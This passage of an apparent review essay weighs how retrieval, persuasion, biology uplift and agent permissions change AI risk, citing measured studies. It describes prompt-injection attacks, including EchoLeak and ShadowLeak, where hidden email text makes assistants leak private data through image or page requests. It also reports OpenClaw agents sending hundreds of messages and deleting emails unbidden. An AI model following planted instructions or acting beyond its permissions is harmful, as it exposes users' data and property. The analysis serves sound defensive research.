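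| Documents supplied | Harmful answers, compared with no documents |
| --- | --- |
| One contains the answer | Higher for all five models, and the highest of the four conditions |
| On the same topic, without the answer | About the same or lower for three models, slightly higher for one, clearly higher for one |
| Random and harmless | The lowest of the four conditions for all five models |

The contents of the documents therefore matter a great deal. This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' measurements, since safety may depend little on the number of documents or the accuracy of the search but a lot on whether the documents contain the answer. But it counts against their broader conclusion that the loss of safety hardly depends on what the system retrieves.

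The result for random documents also shows that input length alone doesn't explain the unsafe answers. Long inputs can weaken a model's safeguards, and An and colleagues found more unsafe answers as they added documents. But if length alone were responsible, random documents would have led to as many unsafe answers as relevant ones, and they led to fewer.

Part of that reduction came from models reporting that the documents didn't contain the answer. Without documents, one model refused a question about a violent crime because the request was harmful, but when given random documents, it refused because they were about gardening. Both refusals count as safe, but the second would give little protection if somebody later added a document containing the answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser argue that tests should count these refusals separately, and they are right, because a company's document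 collection changes every week.

An and colleagues' finding about safe documents holds, but more narrowly. Only Qwen-2.5-7B became clearly more harmful when given on-topic documents. In one case it wrote that the documents didn't have the information, then answered the harmful question anyway from what it had learned in training, which is one of the patterns An and colleagues described. Three of the other models did not become more harmful, so harmless documents seem to be a problem for particular models and not for every RAG system.

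The 81.8% also depends on the collection of documents being searched. Suppose half of An and colleagues' questions had retrieved an unsafe set of documents, and Llama-3-8B had still given unsafe answers 7.9% of the time with safe sets and 31.5% with unsafe ones. Its overall rate of unsafe answers would have been 19.7%, and only a fifth of those answers would have come from safe documents. An assistant that answers from a company's holiday rules will rarely find dangerous instructions, but a chatbot that searches the open web can find them much more easily, so its developer can't rely on the documents being harmless.

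The five models were small, with 7 to 14 billion weights, and each answered every question only once. An answer counted as harmful if at least two of three automatic judges flagged it, and the judges often disagreed. Agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The general trends were similar whichever judge scored the answers, so the comparison between kinds of document is more reliable than any single rate of harmful answers.

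Among these five, the models that were best at answering harmless questions from documents tended to give fewer correct answers to harmful questions when the answer was available. Encouragingly, this suggests that skill at RAG and good safeguards can go together, though five models are too few to establish it.

### Training the fault away

In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) examined whether developers could fix the problem through training. They first measured how often four open models gave harmful answers in three set-ups. The RAG set-up always searched for the user's exact words, while the search agent could also choose not to search. The table shows the results for 313 plainly harmful requests.

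| Model | No retrieval | RAG | Search agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion weights | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen-2.5, 14 billion | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% |
| Mistral-NeMo, 8 billion | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% |

All four models did worse with RAG. The largest was no more harmful as a search agent than without retrieval, probably because it could refuse before searching. Within the Qwen family, the larger models were safer in every set-up, contrary to the idea that a more capable model is always more dangerous. Training mattered as well as size, since the Mistral model was the safest without retrieval but lost much of that advantage when it could search.

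Zhan and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-weight agent to answer factual questions more accurately, without rewarding it for anything harmful. Its rate of harmful answers to the same requests rose from 27.3% to 36.3%. The training also taught it to search more often, including for things it shouldn't have looked up. A company that trains a search product mainly to be useful could therefore make it more harmful too.

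Next they mixed harmful requests into the training and rewarded the agent for safe, helpful answers and safe search queries. Its rate of harmful answers fell to 0.2% on the 313 requests, and from 87.3% to 1.9% on a harder set in which people use tricks such as role-play to get round refusals. Its accuracy on trivia questions stayed at 54.9%. By comparison, removing unsafe documents from the accuracy-trained agent's search results lowered its rate of harmful answers on the 313 requests only from 36.3% to 35.2%.

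The method worked less well on the smallest model, which still gave harmful answers to 48.9% of the requests that used tricks. The training requests also came from the same collection as that harder test. An automatic judge supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so the agent may have learned partly what this judge accepts. Even so, the size of the improvement suggests that developers can remove most of this fault without giving up retrieval.

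These experiments complicate the power-to-act view. Attaching documents to a model gives it no power to act, but can change which requests it answers. In the expected-harm formula, this raises *c*, the chance that the system carries out a harmful request. A company that tested a model without documents and then connected it to a search engine would not know how safe the finished product was.

### One bad page among good ones

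A system can cause harm by relying on a bad source even when the question is harmless. If somebody asks which treatment to try or which product to buy, the system should answer, so better refusals don't help. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT gave a developer code from an unreliable page that its search had found. The developer used the code, which exposed his private key, and he lost about $2,500.

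Dong and colleagues tested ordinary questions in work that is separate from Zhan and colleagues' training method, despite the shared name. They prepared 300 cases, each with a harmless question and an unreliable page that a language model had written. When a system searched, they added the page to the end of five real results. A system failed if its answer passed on the harm that the page was designed to cause. Sixty cases covered each of five kinds of harm: misinformation, bias, disguised advertising, harmful advice and hidden instructions.

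One study tested 17 models in up to three set-ups. GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, failed in 90.5% of cases when the software searched for the user's exact words and gave the model the results. It failed in 77.8% when it could call the search tool itself, up to three times. In a deep-research set-up, which splits the question into parts and searches again to fill gaps, it failed in 57.4%.

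More searching explains much of the improvement. The tool-calling version failed in about 74% of cases whether it was allowed three, six or nine searches, because it usually stopped early. When Dong and colleagues forced it to use every search, its failure rate fell to 49.9% with three searches, 43.7% with six and 36.7% with nine. These rates were lower than the deep-research version's with the same number of searches. A developer could therefore make a simple system safer by having it check more sources.

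The benefit may be smaller on the real web. The planted page appeared only in the first search, so every later search returned genuine results. Real misinformation often appears on many sites, and a system that searches for confirmation could find the same false claim again.

The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in only 4.6% of cases when it called the search tool itself. Models that reason at length before answering generally did better than those that don't. Capability seems to reduce risk here, because judging whether a source is reliable takes skill.

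These failure rates are useful for comparing systems, but they are a poor guide to how often systems fail in everyday use. Every test included a bad page, and Dong and colleagues kept only cases in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, failed with the page and succeeded without it. They discarded more than two thirds of the advertising cases and about 93% of the cases with harmful advice or hidden instructions.

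It also shows that reminding a model that some pages might be unreliable has little effect. Having GPT-4.1-mini first remove suspicious pages cut failures by roughly half, although it caught only 44.2% of the planted pages. The same model could recognise many bad pages when that was its only task, but used them when it was trying to answer a question. Developers should therefore make checking sources a separate step.

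A reader may not notice that anything has gone wrong, because misled answers can look as good as the others. Another model rated how helpful the answers seemed, out of 100. For systems that called the search tool themselves, the average was 91.4 with normal results and 92.2 when the results included the planted page.

### How often a bad page turns up

To find out how common poor sources are, Dong and colleagues had a model write questions that 1,000 imaginary people might ask, and collected up to ten Google results for each. A second model classified 380 of the 8,933 pages (4.3%) as probably coming from content farms or similar sites, which publish shallow articles to attract visitors.

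A system usually reads several results, so the chance that it meets at least one such page is higher than 4.3%. If each result is independent of the others, the chance that all five are free of them is 0.957⁵, or about 80%. The chance of at least one is therefore

1 − 0.957⁵ ≈ 20%

With ten results it rises to 36%, and with fifteen, such as three searches with five results each, to 48%.

Real results are not independent, because content farms choose subjects that attract visitors. A question about a miracle diet may bring back several of their pages, while one about railway timetables brings back none. Fewer than 20% of questions would then be affected, but each affected question would have more bad sources. The quality of a page is also an imperfect guide to its accuracy, since a shallow page can be correct and a respectable one wrong.

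The planted pages were about the exact question and contained the specific claim the test checked for, whereas most content farms just repeat familiar material badly. Multiplying the 20% by GPT-4.1-mini's 90.5% therefore doesn't show that 18% of its answers are harmful.

Reading fewer results lowers the chance of reading a bad page but gives each page more influence, so it doesn't solve the problem either. In Dong and colleagues' tests, systems failed more often when the planted page appeared alongside fewer real pages.

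A smaller experiment better shows what happens without planted pages. Dong and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B 1,000 yes-or-no questions about health, with and without Google. Search changed the answer in 46 cases, and in most of these the new answer was more favourable to a risky or unproven treatment, often after the search returned something like a personal blog. The study compared the two sets of answers with each other, not with medical evidence, so some of the changes may have been corrections. Still, at this rate, search would change 46,000 answers a day in a product that handled a million such questions daily, which is why the use-and-scale camp would worry about it.

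### What a plain search engine leaves to the reader

A traditional search engine doesn't solve either problem. It usually lists a public page whatever the person intends to do with it, and it puts bad pages beside good ones, though it leaves the reader to judge them.

Every answer to the harmful requests in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's test was already on Wikipedia, so a search engine could have led the person to the same article. A RAG system that summarises the article saves time but reveals nothing new. When a model adds something dangerous from its training, as Qwen-2.5-7B did, the person gets material that wasn't in the documents. That failure was less common in the test, but it is the one that makes a RAG system clearly different from a search engine.

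For ordinary questions, a search engine gives the reader more evidence for judging an answer than a summary does. Somebody who opens five links can see who published each page, how old it is, whether it is full of advertisements and whether the pages agree. A summary replaces these clues with a single fluent answer. Links to the sources restore some of the clues, but only for readers who open the links. A summary may therefore raise *f*, the chance that nobody catches an error, in the expected-harm formula.

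That doesn't prove people would do better with the links. Many readers are in a hurry and open only the top result. Dong and colleagues didn't test human readers on the same results, so there is no human failure rate to compare with GPT-4.1-mini's 90.5% or Claude Sonnet 4.5's 4.6%. A good search agent may well be more careful than a tired person, though a poor one could be much worse.

A company whose system answers only from its own collection can delete a false document once somebody finds it. A developer whose product searches the open web can't delete a false page or control how the search engine ranks it, so the model has to be much better at judging sources.

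### A test of current commercial systems

The experiments leave out the products most people use. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. Dong and colleagues tested commercial models inside their own software, but not finished search products, because they had no way to insert a page into the results. Finished products may have filters on requests and answers, which could catch many of these failures.

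The companies could run both tests themselves or allow outside researchers to run them. For harmful requests, they should compare all four kinds of input from RAG-Safety-Bench on current products with every safeguard switched on. If documents didn't increase harmful answers, the problem would be limited to older and smaller models. If only documents containing the answer increased them, choosing the collection carefully would be a good defence. If on-topic documents without the answer also increased them, a company could no longer claim that a safe model and safe documents make a safe product.

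The test would need a lot of questions, because a system that fails none of *n* independent questions could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. After a perfect score on 346 questions, the true rate could still be 0.9%, three times the rate at which Llama-3-8B failed without documents. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 questions, and people would have to review many of the answers because automatic judges disagree.

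Research on how assistants handle bad sources lacks a comparison with human readers. Researchers could randomly assign people to see either a list of search results that includes an unreliable page or an assistant's answer based on that list. They would then ask what each person believed or would do, and correct any false beliefs afterwards. If people given the assistant's answer made fewer mistakes, summarising would be safer than leaving readers to judge the sources themselves. If they made more, the assistant, despite being unable to act, would be causing harm that a list of links would have prevented.

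## How much harm a more capable system can do through answers alone

A stronger model should mislead honest readers less often, but it can also give better help to people who intend harm. Suppose an AI system is only allowed to answer the person who asks, as Karnofsky wanted for tool AI. The capability camp expects this system to become much more dangerous as its model improves, because it could explain crimes that very few people now know how to commit. The power-to-act camp expects a smaller increase, because a person would still have to carry them out.

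Most tests of how much harm a system's answers alone can do have been in biology, where people must do physical work to act on an answer, and in persuasion, where reading the answer is enough.

### Why the comparison is with a search engine

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found that 68.8% of beginners with access to AI managed to grow cells to a set standard, compared with 55.3% of beginners with only the internet. Without the internet-only group, a reader might credit the AI with successes that would have happened anyway.

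Uplift can be a ratio or a difference:

ratio = success rate with AI ÷ success rate with search

difference = success rate with AI − success rate with search

For growing cells, the ratio is about 1.25 and the difference is 13.5 percentage points. We need both figures because a large ratio can describe a small change. If AI raised success from 0.1% to 0.4%, the ratio would be 4, but a thousand attempts would produce only three more successes. A rise from 40% to 80% has a ratio of only 2 but would produce 400 more successes.

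"Search" here means an ordinary search engine without AI. Many search engines now show an AI-written summary above the links, so researchers have to block it or tell participants to avoid it. A company deciding whether to release a new model might also compare it with the older models people can already use, which would usually make the new model's uplift look smaller.

### A trial in a real laboratory

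Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. The researchers randomly selected 77 who could use AI as well as the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent four hours a day, five days a week, in a fully equipped laboratory. Their only training was in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, in how to use language models.

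Participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The trial therefore says more about what the models could do than about what an ordinary customer would get. (Even an ordinary product may refuse less often when it answers from retrieved documents.)

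Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and people with AI also finished that task about six days earlier.

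AI seems to have helped people get started and make partial progress. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Both groups still named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the trial, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

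After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the five tasks in a Bayesian model, so that the results on each task informed the estimates for the others. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made success less likely, but they estimated an 85.5% probability that its effect was positive.

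The same model estimated an improvement of only 1.32 times for the core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so it would be a mistake to cube 1.42 and conclude that AI nearly triples a beginner's chance of completing three tasks.

### What nine successes can show

The trial was too small to rule out that AI helped. The main comparison included only nine successes in total, and two more with AI would have put that group ahead. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

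The trial's result does count strongly against a very large effect. Before it came out, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would succeed. If the true rate with AI were 27%, about 21 people in that group would be expected to complete the core tasks, and a result as low as the four who did would be extremely unlikely. METR (2026), an essay by one of the trial's senior authors, reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

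The 5.2% figure doesn't measure the chance that a beginner with a chatbot could make a dangerous virus. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials and tested each task separately, whereas a real attacker would have to obtain both and complete the whole project. But an attacker might also have more than eight weeks and might learn to use the models better than the participants did. Some participants hardly used them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

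A later analysis gives another reason not to treat the result as a permanent limit. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a review of the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a workable plan in their last attempt. The models had often given wrong advice at the planning stage, which requires no practical skill. The original analysis had made a lack of practical skill look like the main problem, because it suggested that 56 people chose the right materials and only 12 of them then succeeded at the bench.

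If 12 of 29 succeeded, the success rate for the practical part was about 41%, roughly twice what the earlier count implied. That may be too high for the whole group, since the people who found a workable plan may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, so better answers might remove some of what looked like a physical barrier. They examined only the AI group, so we can't tell from their analysis how much greater the uplift over search would now be.

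### Why beginners gain more at a computer

AI helped beginners far more in a study where all the tasks were done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had backgrounds in fields such as English or philosophy and alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and most did a single task under one condition.

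AI multiplied beginners' average accuracy by about 3.4, from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe beginners with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The 3.4 figure is fairer to compare with Hong and colleagues' 1.42. Beginners with AI also beat experts, who had only the internet, on three of the four sets of problems where a comparison was possible.

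The two studies used many of the same models, so model capability doesn't explain much of the difference. The kind of work explains it better. On a written problem, a model can produce the whole answer and the person only has to submit it. The models often scored higher alone than with a beginner's help. In a laboratory, a person has to carry out the advice by hand and notice when something looks wrong. A beginner may not recognise a bad instruction until weeks of work have failed.

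On one of the eight sets of problems, a long virology task, people with AI did no better than people without it (0.534 against 0.582). Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper for this task, and they suspect AI didn't help because participants only had to interpret the paper and didn't have to find it. This is plausible, but the result is weak evidence because part of the instructions was accidentally missing and models sometimes refused to help. Across all the problems, the researchers' analysis of the written answers suggests that AI helped more by correcting major errors than by explaining things or gathering information.

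Almost 90% of the participants with AI reported no difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, so the safeguards can't have done much to stop these beginners. However, they were answering test questions, and a company might have reacted differently to an obvious plan for an attack.

### What stronger models offer trained people

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model fell short of CB-2, its threshold for help with novel weapons.

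This doesn't contradict the laboratory trial, because Mythos 5 is about a year newer than the models tested there and the statement is about groups that can pay for equipment and trained staff. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that experience mattered, but all their participants were near beginners.

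If the review is right, beginners are the wrong people to watch for an early warning, because people with a little training may be able to use a model's advice much sooner. People with a biology degree also far outnumber leading specialists.

Anthropic was judging its own model, and its statement includes no estimate of how many more people would succeed at a physical task. No laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by October 2026. Without one, nobody can say whether the uplift of about 1.4 times has stayed the same or grown several times larger.

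### Persuasion

An argument can affect its reader without any laboratory work. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues accept that even a sandboxed system has some power over the world. Recent experiments have measured part of that power.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers randomly paired them with an AI or a human that tried to persuade them, or with an AI that chatted about something unrelated. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human.

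The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. Most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the unrelated chat.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
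| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This coaching reduced the AI's lead over them from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

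In the fourth experiment, each person received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. An earlier version of the paper reported nearly three times. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is much more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

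The AI's advantage on policy questions came mostly from the amount it wrote. It answered in under a second and wrote 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed opinions more, whether or not the claims were true, and people were very bad at noticing when their partner had told them something false.

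These results compare AI with people rather than stronger models with weaker ones, so they are more limited evidence about the effects of rising capability than they first appear. If most of the AI's advantage comes from writing quickly and at length, a somewhat weaker model might have much of it too, and a developer could reduce it by limiting the length of answers. However, even the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as coached champions, and a campaign could run thousands of copies at once.

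When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A lasting change of two points could matter in a close election if it affected enough voters, but the participants were paid to hold a long conversation, and most voters would not have one without being paid.

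### When people supply the agency

The capability camp can argue that an AI system could contribute to a catastrophe without ever acting. A person can have the goal, make the plan and carry it out, while the AI supplies only the knowledge that the person lacks. Many accounts of an AI catastrophe involve a system that is highly capable, makes its own plans and understands how to gain power, but on this argument no single system needs all three qualities.

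Stuxnet, a malicious program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no goals of its own. People spent years planning the attack and collecting the intelligence it needed. An answer-only AI would similarly serve other people's goals if officials in a ruthless government asked it how to break into foreign networks, tried its suggestions and reported the results back to it. The same loop could turn Scientist AI into an agent, except that here people would carry out the actions instead of software.

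An AI that can give expert answers may arrive years before one that could plan and carry out an attack by itself, so safeguards designed for autonomous systems could come too late.

The power-to-act camp has a good reply, that relying on people to carry out a system's answers makes harm harder to do. People are slow, which gives the police or a company's security team more time to notice. They have to buy materials and talk to each other, which leaves evidence. They can also refuse, and courts can punish those who don't. Software that acts directly might do the same damage in minutes, and the threat of prison wouldn't deter it.

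But an answer-only system can weaken some of these protections by reducing the number of people a plot needs. Suppose a plot needs ten specialists, and each has a 20% chance of refusing or going to the police. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the system can replace seven of them, the chance rises to 0.8³, or about 51%. The plot would be almost five times as likely to proceed without anyone refusing or going to the police, even though the system has no more permissions than before.

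AI may make less difference than this calculation suggests, because real conspirators don't decide independently and their leaders choose people who are likely to be loyal. A model that runs on a company's servers also leaves a record of what people asked it, which investigators can use, but the company has no such record if the conspirators download a model and run it themselves. Punishment does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack or who works for the government that ordered it.

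Persuasion could also weaken the human check if a misaligned system convinced a reviewer to approve plans they should reject. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments don't show that this would work. Moving somebody 13 points on a policy question, or getting 21 pence for a children's charity, takes much less persuasion than getting somebody to help with a crime. The more realistic worry is that a reviewer would approve something harmful because every step sounded reasonable.

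### A trial that would measure the increase

To measure how steeply the risk from a model's answers rises with capability, researchers would need to vary only the model. They could randomly assign people to use a search engine without AI, a model from mid-2025, or the strongest current model. Neither model should have tools, since the question is about answers alone, and the tasks should be harmless but require the same skills as dangerous work. The trial should include both trained biologists and beginners.

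The number of participants depends on the effect the researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two groups. If search alone gives 6.6%, as it did for Hong and colleagues, about 80 people per group would be enough to detect a rise of 15 percentage points, which METR gives as an example of a larger effect. Detecting a doubling to 13.2% would take about 320 per group. Hong and colleagues' trial was therefore large enough to find a dramatic change but much too small to find a doubling.

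Their trial cost $1.9 million, but METR argues that a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. It proposes running trials about every six months, because companies release new models faster than anyone can finish a trial. Including the same older model in each trial would help researchers tell whether the AI has improved or people have become better at using it.

If the strongest model did no better than the 2025 one, physical skill would probably be the main barrier, and better answers would add little risk in biology for now. If it raised success by 15 points or more, answers alone could become much more dangerous, as the capability camp argues. Real-world risk might still rise more slowly than laboratory success. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged a human-caused outbreak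 to be only twice as likely if a future study found fivefold uplift.

Researchers would need a separate version of the trial to test persuasion. They would give weaker and stronger models the same limits on speed and length, let people talk to them repeatedly over several months, and measure a decision that costs more than £1. If the stronger models changed more decisions, the danger would come from better arguments, and shorter answers would not remove it.

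## What changes when a system is allowed to act

In those trials, a model's answer could do harm only after a person had read it and decided to use it. An agent can act without that step. Giving the same model more permissions shows how much difference this makes, and a software engineer named Chris Boyd did roughly that in early 2026. He was using OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to its owner's accounts and tools, to send him a news digest each morning. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that after he gave it access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to random contacts.

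Boyd blamed badly written software, and his experience is only anecdotal evidence. But the new permission made a fault much more disruptive. A fault in the digest would have given him a strange email to delete. When the software malfunctioned with access to iMessage, it reached other people before he could stop it.

### Errors that nobody reads first

Suppose two systems each handle a million tasks a year. One gives answers, and the other is an agent that does the work itself. The agent has a better model, so it makes a fifth as many errors. These numbers are invented.

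| | Answering system | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 0.2% |
| Errors | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of errors that take effect | 5% (users act on them) | 100% |
| Losses | 500 | 2,000 |

The agent uses the more reliable model but causes four times as many losses as the answering system, because *f*, the chance in the expected-harm formula that nothing stops an error, rises from 0.05 to 1. If both products used the weaker model, the agent would cause 10,000 losses, twenty times as many as the answering system. To reduce the agent's losses to 500, its developer would have to cut its error rate to 0.05%, or its owner would need a reviewer who catches three out of four errors.

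The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that users act on 5% of the errors. At 20%, the two systems would cause equal losses, and above that the agent would be safer. The 5% figure may be too optimistic when answers are fluent. In Dong and colleagues' tests of search assistants, answers that relied on a planted page seemed just as helpful as the others.

It also matters why users ignore the other 95%. If they notice the mistakes, their judgment is a real safeguard. But suppose they act on only 5% of all answers, right or wrong. The answering system then produces 49,500 useful results and 500 losses, or one loss for every 99 useful results. The agent produces 998,000 useful results and 2,000 losses, or one for every 499. The agent does more damage in total but less per useful result. The example therefore supports the power-to-act view only if users reject wrong answers more often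 than right ones.

### Long tasks and lasting damage

An agent's task usually takes many steps, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that a task of 20 steps contains at least one error is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

To get only 0.2% of such tasks wrong, the agent in the example could make only about one mistake in 10,000 steps. This calculation is too pessimistic for an agent that checks its work. An agent that detects a failed payment can try again, and a good one may recover from most of its mistakes.

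The calculation is too optimistic when one mistake leads to others. Qi and colleagues warn that a minor error early in a task can cascade into actions with serious effects. For example, an agent that misreads a supplier's name may look up the wrong account, pay it, and file the receipt as proof that it paid the right company, so that a later check of its records would seem to show that the payment was correct.

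Some actions also can't be undone. *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), an entry in an incident database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes an OpenClaw agent that kept deleting emails until somebody intervened in an emergency. With a backup, this would have been mostly a nuisance. In the invented example, if owners could reverse 90% of the agent's errors before they caused losses, only 200 losses would remain, fewer than the answering system causes. Making actions reversible can therefore improve safety as much as using a better model. But a backup can't recall a private message that somebody has already read, and a bank may not be able to recover a payment.

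### How an attacker can use text to control an agent

People can also cause mistakes deliberately, through prompt injection. As in RAG, the instructions, the request and any documents reach the model as one piece of text. Developers train models to follow the right instructions, but nothing in the input forces a model to treat a document only as information, so it can end up following a command written in one.

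Databases have a similar weakness, which programmers can prevent by checking that whatever a user types fits a fixed format. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that this check doesn't work for language models because ordinary language has no fixed format. Developers can train a filter to recognise suspicious text, but an attacker can keep rewording a request until the filter misses it.

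Suppose a criminal sends the agent that pays the plumber a fake invoice, with a hidden line telling it to use a different bank account. A chatbot that read the invoice might give its user the wrong account number, and the user might notice. The agent might simply send the money to that account. The attacker only needs a way to get the agent to read their text, not a password or access to the agent itself. If the attack works, the attacker can use whatever permissions the agent has.

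People have already tried this outside the laboratory. Malay Mail reports that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found instructions for agents hidden on real websites in early 2026, including one that told any agent reading it to delete its database. These were attempted attacks, and finding them doesn't show how often they succeed.

### EchoLeak and the limits of read-only access

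Allowing a system only to read and answer may not avoid the problem. In early 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Outlook and Teams, seemed to be limited in this way. It could read an employee's emails and files, but it couldn't send an email by itself. The company Aim Security then found a flaw, called EchoLeak, that let an outsider steal private data through Copilot.

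The outsider sent the employee an ordinary-looking email with hidden instructions. Later, the employee asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved that email along with other material. The instructions made Copilot put private information into a reference to an outside image. The program that displayed the answer loaded the image automatically, and the request for the image carried the information to the outsider. The employee didn't have to click on anything, and Copilot's answer gave no sign of where the instructions had come from.

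Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from a product in real use. Researchers demonstrated the attack, and nobody has found evidence that criminals used it. Aim Security told Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and both made it public in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, both high scores for a product meant to summarise documents.

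The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's deep research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. The tool could read the user's inbox and visit web pages. To visit a page, it had to send the page's address to another computer, and an address can include other information. Hidden instructions in an email could therefore make the tool send out private data while it seemed only to be reading the web. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the victim's computer might not have recorded it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Again, there was no known campaign against users.

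These cases weaken Karnofsky's distinction between showing a plan and carrying it out, because software can act while it displays an answer or fetches a page. They don't show that a reading tool must turn into an agent, since engineers had given the surrounding software the ability to contact outside computers and could restrict that ability once they understood the flaw. But anyone who wants a read-only system has to check the permissions of every program that handles the model's output, as well as the tools the model can call.

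### Which permissions matter most

EchoLeak and ShadowLeak each needed three permissions: access to private data, exposure to text from people the owner doesn't trust, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them would have prevented the leak. A fourth permission, to take irreversible actions, is dangerous even without the other three because a mistake alone can cause harm.

The table applies the four to Copilot as it was before the fix and to three of the reference systems.

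| System | Private data | Untrusted text | Outward communication | Irreversible actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant with a fixed company collection | Yes | No, if only staff can add documents | No, if its display loads nothing from outside | No |
| Copilot before the fix | Yes | Yes, through emails | Yes, by accident | No |
| Chatbot with web search | Only what the user tells it | Yes | Yes, through searches and page requests | Normally none |
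| Personal agent with email and payments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Counting an agent's tools is a poor substitute for listing the actions it can take. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* points out that one tool can allow many different actions. For example, a single connection to the code-sharing site GitHub may let an agent both read proposed changes and add its own code. The paper's framework therefore assesses actions, with separate entries for making business transactions, issuing official statements and managing files.

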